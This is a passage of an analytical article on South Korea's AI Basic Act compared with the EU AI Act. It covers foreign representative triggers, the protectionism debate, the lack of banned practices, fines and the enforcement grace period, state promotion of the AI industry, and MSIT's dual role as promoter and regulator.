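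A bill introduced on 3 August 2026 by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers could fill that gap. It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, a power similar to the Commission's but with more emphasis on cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 others, would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. On 7 August, An Se-jun reported that all the recent bills were still at the public notice or committee stage.

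### Which foreign companies need a representative

Article 4 extends the Act to activities abroad that affect South Korea's market or users, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. A Canadian company with Korean subscribers must therefore label its output even if it has no office in the country. The EU AI Act similarly covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, as well as foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output for use there.

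Under Article 36, some foreign AI businesses with no address or office in South Korea must also appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to MSIT. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the triggers in the final Decree. A company needs a representative if it meets any one of them:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$660 million) in the previous year.
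- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year.
- It had an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year.
- MSIT has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

The fourth trigger was broader in the draft, where it covered companies that MSIT had asked for data after an incident. The trigger will have little effect during the grace period, when MSIT is generally not imposing fines.

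Take a Canadian company whose app writes summaries of meetings. It has total revenue of 40 billion won, of which 12 billion comes from the app, and 20,000 Korean users a day. MSIT has never fined it. The company meets only the second trigger, but that is enough. (Shin & Kim's summary of the revenue tests does not limit them to sales in South Korea.)

The representative would have little to do and would mostly be a contact for MSIT. Shin & Kim list three tasks: filing safety results for the largest models, asking MSIT whether a system is high-impact, and supporting the measures required for high-impact AI. None of these applies to a summarising app whose main duty is to label its output.

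The EU uses a different test. Article 22 of its AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative, and Article 54 does the same for foreign providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones. Company size is irrelevant. The two approaches can give opposite results:

| Foreign company with no local office | Representative in South Korea | Representative in the EU |
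|---|---|---|
| Meeting app built on another company's model, 12 billion won in AI revenue | Yes | No |
| Start-up selling hiring software, 1 billion won in revenue, few Korean users | No | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Developer of a leading general-purpose model, over 1 trillion won in revenue | Yes | Yes |

### A formula from Korean privacy law

The Korean triggers probably came from an older domestic rule. In September 2018, South Korea created a domestic agent system to make foreign online companies more responsible for protecting users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Youngsik Kim Proposes 'Google Proxy Law'*. The rule later moved into the Personal Information Protection Act. Its text, given in Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents*, requires a written appointment, an address or office in South Korea and a set list of tasks, including handing over documents.

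The original decree for that system covered foreign companies with 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from online services, or personal data on an average of one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year. It also covered companies that the regulator had asked for documents after a privacy incident. The draft AI Decree repeated all four tests almost exactly, with AI services in place of online services. It is much closer to that earlier decree than to Articles 22 and 54. Other Korean regulators use parts of the same formula. In March 2026, for example, the Fair Trade Commission proposed a 1 trillion won revenue test for foreign online sellers, according to the law firm Hwawoo (2026).

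The EU may still have had an indirect influence. Its General Data Protection Regulation also requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative, and it took effect a few months before South Korea created its system.

### The protectionism dispute

ITIF says that Article 36 singles out foreign firms. It argues that risky uses of AI should trigger oversight wherever the company is based, and that treating foreign firms more strictly leaves a loophole for domestic ones. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, describes the rule as part of a longer history of protectionist legislation, including network charges that favour Korean telecoms firms over companies such as Netflix and Meta. But Mok also reports that Korean AI companies say the Act burdens them more than it burdens their foreign competitors.

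Defenders of requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea usually argue that MSIT cannot enforce the law abroad without someone to contact. A Korean company already has an address where officials can deliver an order or inspect records, so it doesn't need a representative. The main duties on labelling, safety and high-impact AI apply to domestic and foreign companies alike. The EU also requires only foreign providers to appoint representatives, so the requirement alone is weak evidence of protectionism.

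ITIF has a better argument about the triggers. The meeting app needs a representative because of its revenue, while a small foreign seller of hiring software does not, even though hiring software could do more harm. ITIF would require representatives only for high-impact AI, which would bring the rule closer to Article 22. The current triggers also weaken the enforcement argument, because they leave MSIT with no local contact at small foreign companies, including any that run little-known deepfake apps. MSIT can easily reach Korean start-ups of the same size, which gives some support to their complaint.

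Requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative does not guarantee enforcement. Some met an older representative requirement in South Korea's privacy law by appointing shell companies, The Asia Business Daily reported. Since October 2025, that law has required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to name the subsidiary as its representative.

Compliance with Article 36 has been slow. Seulgi Son of the news site DigitalToday found some time after April 2026 that Anthropic was the only foreign AI company to have reported a representative to MSIT. A ministry official said that OpenAI was also covered, and that the grace period postponed only the punishment. The official said companies were still working out how much authority a representative should have, and were less worried about the fine than about the effect on their contracts and their position under international law.

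## No banned uses, small fines and state promotion of the industry

The EU AI Act makes some uses of AI illegal however carefully a company manages them. The Korean Act has no such category. Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally banned eight practices, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* lists:

- Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- Exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty
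- Social scoring, which means judging people by their behaviour or character and then treating them worse in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did
- Predicting from a profile alone whether someone will commit a crime
- Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- Recognising emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
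- Identifying people in public places through live biometrics for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

A ninth ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying". It covers apps that create fake nude images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Both laws exempt AI for national defence and security. In December 2024, the lawmaker Lee Geon-tae objected that the Korean exemption alone seemed to remove half of what the law covered. An MSIT official replied that the EU's law leaves out national security too. The exchange appears in *Significance, Contents, and Limitations of the Korean Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Yang Seung-yub of the Korea Labor Institute.

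### A city that scores its residents

In the EU, a city cannot legally decide who gets a subsidised flat by using software that scores residents on their parking fines, their neighbours' complaints and their social media posts. This is illegal because the score harms people in a setting that has little to do with the data. Having an official review each file would not necessarily make it legal.

In South Korea, the software falls within a listed area because Article 2(4), in CSET's translation, includes public bodies' decisions on who qualifies for a service. If the score largely determines who gets a flat, the system is probably high-impact. Its supplier can still sell it but has to meet the Article 34 duties. Those duties might not apply if a housing officer genuinely reviews each application. The city, as a buyer, is probably a "user" and has none of these duties.

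Other laws might still stop the city. Article 20 of South Korea's General Act on Public Administration allows an authority to fully automate a decision only where a statute permits it, and never where the authority has discretion. Privacy law also limits how the city can reuse residents' data. A court could block the scheme on these grounds, but someone would first have to bring a case, and neither law prohibits social scoring as such.

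The example is plausible because the Korean state already combines data about residents to run its welfare system. One system uses signs such as unpaid phone bills to find people who are missing out on support. Unlike social scoring, it aims to help them. But Yang warns that if officials relied on AI alone to detect benefit fraud, a biased model could cut off people who need the money to live. APC (2025) raises similar concerns about welfare fraud detection, and about how officials obtain consent to use people's data.

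The Assembly has approved a separate law to promote AI in public administration, according to MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use*. An Se-jun reported that a July 2026 bill by Chae Hyun-il and 11 other lawmakers would require public bodies to review security before using AI and to prevent data leaks. Those measures would make the city's scoring system more secure but no fairer.

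### Emotion recognition in a call centre

Now suppose a call centre installs software that listens to its staff and rates how cheerful or irritated they sound, so that managers can decide who needs a warning. The EU bans this. (The call centre could analyse its customers' emotions instead, but the EU classes that use as high-risk.)

Korean law is much less clear. The Act's biometric category covers only criminal investigations, and its closest workplace example is recruitment. The software might still be high-impact if the ratings led to dismissals, because the Act's high-impact list includes judgments that significantly affect a person's rights. Even then, the duties would fall on the supplier. The bill to cover AI that manages workers would settle whether the software is high-impact, but would not ban it.

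Korean labour law requires companies with at least 30 employees to have a labour-management council, where they must discuss installing equipment to monitor workers. The employer can install the equipment even if the workers object.

A video interview tool like the one in MSIT's sample compliance file would be illegal in the EU if it inferred candidates' emotions from their faces, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the workplace ban on emotion recognition to recruitment. South Korea's act would allow the tool but require its supplier to have a risk plan.

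### What other Korean laws prohibit

South Korea deals with some of the same harms through other laws, and occasionally more harshly than the EU does.

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case. Since October 2024, making one without the person's consent has carried up to seven years in prison in South Korea, even if the maker never meant to share it. Knowingly possessing or watching one carries up to three years. The law targets the people who make and view the images, while the new EU ban targets the tools. A Korean prosecutor might be able to charge an app's developer as an accomplice, but the EU's approach is more direct, since one app can have many users.

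South Korea is stricter than the EU on elections. Its Public Official Election Act bans campaigning with realistic AI-generated deepfakes during the 90 days before a vote and requires labels on them at other times. Breaking the 90-day ban is punishable by up to seven years in prison. The EU AI Act requires only a label at any time.

Privacy law is the broadest of these tools. In February 2025, almost a year before the AI Basic Act applied, the Personal Information Protection Commission announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The commission was concerned that the app might be breaching the Personal Information Protection Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The app returned to Korean app stores in late April, after the company revised its privacy terms. The commission could therefore already restrict a popular AI product quickly. It can also impose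 large penalties, because a 2023 amendment raised the maximum to 3% of a company's turnover, excluding revenue unrelated to the breach.

But privacy law mainly governs how companies handle personal data. A call centre that had a legal basis for recording its employees and stored the recordings safely might satisfy the privacy commission and still rate their moods. Social scoring and workplace emotion recognition are the largest remaining gaps.

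### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40 of the AI Basic Act, MSIT can investigate a company it suspects of breaching the duties on labelling, the largest models or high-impact AI. Officials can demand documents and inspect the company's premises. If they find a breach, MSIT can order the company to stop or fix it.

Article 42 sets criminal penalties for people who leak secrets they learned through their work for the presidential AI council. Article 43 sets the fines for companies. According to Choi, only three breaches can lead to a fine: failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order from MSIT.

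MSIT cannot fine a company directly for an unlabelled deepfake, though press accounts differ on this. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) distinguishes the fine for a missing notice from the corrective order for a missing label.

| Breach | MSIT's first step | When MSIT can impose a fine |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice of generative or high-impact AI | Fine | Immediately |
| No domestic representative | Fine | Immediately |
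| Missing or unclear label on AI output | Corrective order | If the company disobeys |
| Breach of the high-impact duties | Corrective order | If the company disobeys |
| Breach of the safety duties for the largest models | Corrective order | If the company disobeys |

If the developer of the Canadian meeting app from the previous section never tells Korean users that AI writes the summaries, MSIT can fine it at once. If the developer tells them but doesn't mark the files they download, MSIT must order it to add the marks before imposing a fine.

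This seems the wrong way round, because the two breaches that MSIT can fine immediately are fairly formal, while a company that ignores the risks of a high-impact medical device first gets a chance to correct itself. But it is much harder to tell whether a company's risk management is good enough than whether it has appointed a representative, so giving it time to fix its risk management is reasonable if someone is checking.

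The maximum fine is 30 million won in every case, or about €17,000. The EU AI Act has three tiers. For large companies, the ceiling is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

- €35 million or 7% for banned practices
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency duties
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators false or misleading information

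For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. This makes a big difference to the comparison:

| Breach | South Korea | EU, company with €10 billion turnover | EU, start-up with €1 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | No ban | €700 million | €70,000 |
| High-risk or transparency duties | About €17,000 | €300 million | €30,000 |
| Misleading regulators | Not in Article 43 | €100 million | €10,000 |

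The EU's 3% tier is a fairer comparison for the Korean cap than the 7% tier commentators often use, which covers practices that the Korean Act doesn't prohibit. For the large company, the EU maximum under the 3% tier is still more than 17,000 times the Korean maximum, an amount such a company earns in less than a minute. For the start-up, the EU maximum is less than twice the Korean one, and below a turnover of roughly €570,000 the Korean cap is higher. South Korea's leniency therefore benefits big companies far more than the small ones it is often meant to help.

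### The grace period

Even these fines are mostly on hold. When MSIT released its draft Decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. By the time the Act took effect, MSIT had extended the grace period to investigations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported in January that MSIT would investigate only in exceptional cases, involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage.

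Shin & Kim include corrective orders in the pause, which makes sense because MSIT issues them after investigating. MSIT could presumably still order a company to stop in the exceptional cases. The duties still apply, since the pause is only MSIT's enforcement policy.

MSIT does not appear to have announced what will happen after 22 January 2027. The words "at least" leave it free to extend the pause, and the revision of the guidelines on high-impact AI gives it a practical reason to do so. In September 2026, Seoul Shinmun's *Government to Clarify High-Impact AI Criteria in First Half of Next Year* reported that the government had begun this revision, aiming for January 2027 but allowing itself until the middle of the year. If the pause ended on time and the guidelines were late, companies could face orders based on criteria that MSIT was still rewriting.

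Companies need clearer guidance, even on the labelling rules, which were supposed to be among the simpler parts of the law. By late September, MSIT's help desk for the Act had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency duties (Cho Byeo-ri, *Gaps in Interpretation Across the AI Basic Act*, 2026).

### The promotional chapter

Chapter III of the Act, on developing AI technology and the AI industry, has 17 articles in the official English text (2026), while six articles impose duties on business. The amendments of January 2026 added three articles, all of them promotional, bringing the Act's total from 43 to 46.

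The chapter authorises the state to help the industry in many ways:

- **Training data.** MSIT supports the production and distribution of data for training AI, funds projects that create it, and must set up a system for supplying it to companies.
- **Data centres.** The government can give administrative and financial help to people who build and run them.
- **Clusters.** The state can designate areas where AI companies gather, and support the companies there.
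- **Small firms.** They get special support, and there are separate measures for start-ups.
- **Talent.** The government is to train specialists and attract experts from abroad.

The National Assembly passed the latest amendments on 30 December 2025. Some took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026, including a reorganisation of the presidential AI council and more support for specialists. The rest took effect on 21 July, and Edaily's *Six Months of the AI Basic Act* (2026) highlights those on public purchasing and vulnerable groups.

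Public bodies must now give priority consideration to AI products and services when making purchases. Under the draft Decree described in Shin & Kim's *Advance Notice of Amendments to the AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree* (2026), a product would qualify if the Korean AI promotion association confirmed that it used AI, or if MSIT added it by notice. This preference is much broader than the one for high-impact systems that have undergone an impact assessment. A city choosing between ordinary software and AI would have to consider the AI first, even if nobody had assessed its effects on people's rights.

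The amendments also created a category of "AI-vulnerable" people, who have difficulty using AI products. The state must listen to them when it makes policy and can pay some or all of their costs. The draft included disabled people, those aged 65 or over, recipients of basic welfare, job seekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region. "Vulnerable" here mainly means lacking access to AI, whereas Article 5 of the EU AI Act aims to protect vulnerable people from AI that exploits them.

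Other changes let universities and companies set up AI research institutes with MSIT's permission, and let ministries ask for investment in AI start-ups through a state venture capital fund.

The EU AI Act contains far fewer measures to promote the industry. It requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision, and gives small companies priority access. The EU funds AI through separate programmes, such as the Horizon Europe research programme and InvestAI, which the Commission launched in 2025 to mobilise €200 billion. South Korea put its support for AI in the same law as its rules, so counting the articles on promotion in each law exaggerates how differently the two governments treat the industry.

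Much of Chapter III sets out what the government may or should support, but the money comes from the annual budget. President Lee Jae-myung's 2026 budget set aside about 10.1 trillion won for AI, roughly three times the previous year's figure. The government could have spent most of that without the AI Basic Act.

### Is the law only symbolic?

Several Korean scholars doubt that the Act does much to protect people. In *A Study on Criminal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Park Se-young called its effectiveness "still questionable". Yang argues that the Act has detailed policies for industry but only abstract ones for fundamental rights, and no effective way to stop harmful AI in advance. Yang also argues that advance notice does little for people whose only alternative is not to use the service. Yang considers the Act closer to the American approach than the European one, and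 traces its definition of generative AI to President Biden's 2023 executive order.

Yang's complaint that the Act neglects welfare is weaker, because the listed area on eligibility for public services seems to cover decisions about benefits. But the point about prevention is strong, because the Act's only means of keeping a dangerous use of AI off the market is MSIT's power to order a company to stop, and MSIT has largely suspended that power.

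In November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won of Bae, Kim & Lee criticized the Act for leaving it unclear who owes which duties (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?*). Kang also said that it lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible, and for helping victims, when an AI system's action causes an accident. This matters more as companies put AI agents to work, because they can book, buy or delete things without a person approving each step.

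ITIF, by contrast, likes the law's combination of strategy and promotion but thinks that "blunt regulatory triggers" and broad definitions could undermine that combination. It wants the Assembly to limit the definition of "AI system" to systems that create new governance problems, so that the rules don't cover ordinary software. Korean companies had similar worries in early 2025. According to a report from the free-market think tank CFE, they welcomed the promised support and a clearer legal framework but feared that MSIT would apply the vague high-impact category too widely.

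People call the law both toothless and burdensome, and it can be both. Its duties are vague and its penalties weak, so it costs the most to careful companies, which needed it least. They pay lawyers to classify their products, write risk plans and keep records for five years, while a company that does nothing risks, at worst, an order followed by a fine of €17,000.

The government answers that it meant to keep regulation to a minimum and wanted companies to learn the rules before it punished anyone. Some of the industry approves. In October 2026, Sim Jae-min reported in *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act Is a Reference Case for Global Regulation* that putting guidance before punishment was attracting interest abroad. Amazon's cloud business is not neutral, because it sells AI services in South Korea. Still, a year of guidance is a sensible way to introduce duties that many companies don't yet understand,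 provided that enforcement follows.

The Act is more than symbolic. Companies have sent hundreds of questions to the help desk, which they would not have done if they were ignoring it, and an order to withdraw a product could cost a company far more than any fine. But so far the Act depends mainly on companies' willingness to comply. Foreign companies have been slow to report their representatives, which suggests that this willingness has limits.

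### One ministry in two roles

MSIT has to promote the AI industry and also punish companies that break the rules. It writes the guidelines on which systems are high-impact, answers companies' questions about them, decides whether to investigate, and chose to suspend most investigations. These roles can conflict even if no official is corrupt. If a Korean company that the ministry had funded released a harmful product, a strict order against the company would also reflect badly on the ministry's own policy.

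There are good reasons for the arrangement. The ministry understands the technology, and a new regulator would take years to build the same expertise. Companies may also ask for advice more readily from an office that wants them to succeed.

The EU has not fully separated the two roles either. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and also promotes AI in Europe. But national authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, and Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires those authorities to act independently and impartially. The Korean Act has no comparable authority to supervise the companies that MSIT supports.

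Other Korean bodies provide some balance, as the privacy commission did with DeepSeek, but this may become harder if the government coordinates AI policy more tightly. On 6 November 2026, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential AI council, said that ministries should follow a common direction centred on the AI Basic Act when they write or amend their own laws. The Electronic Times reported that he aimed to make the rules predictable for companies and reassuring for the public. Consistency would help companies that now deal with several regulators. But if it meant bringing the privacy commission or the labour ministry into line with MSIT's lighter approach, South Korea would lose some of the protection that makes up for the lack of bans.
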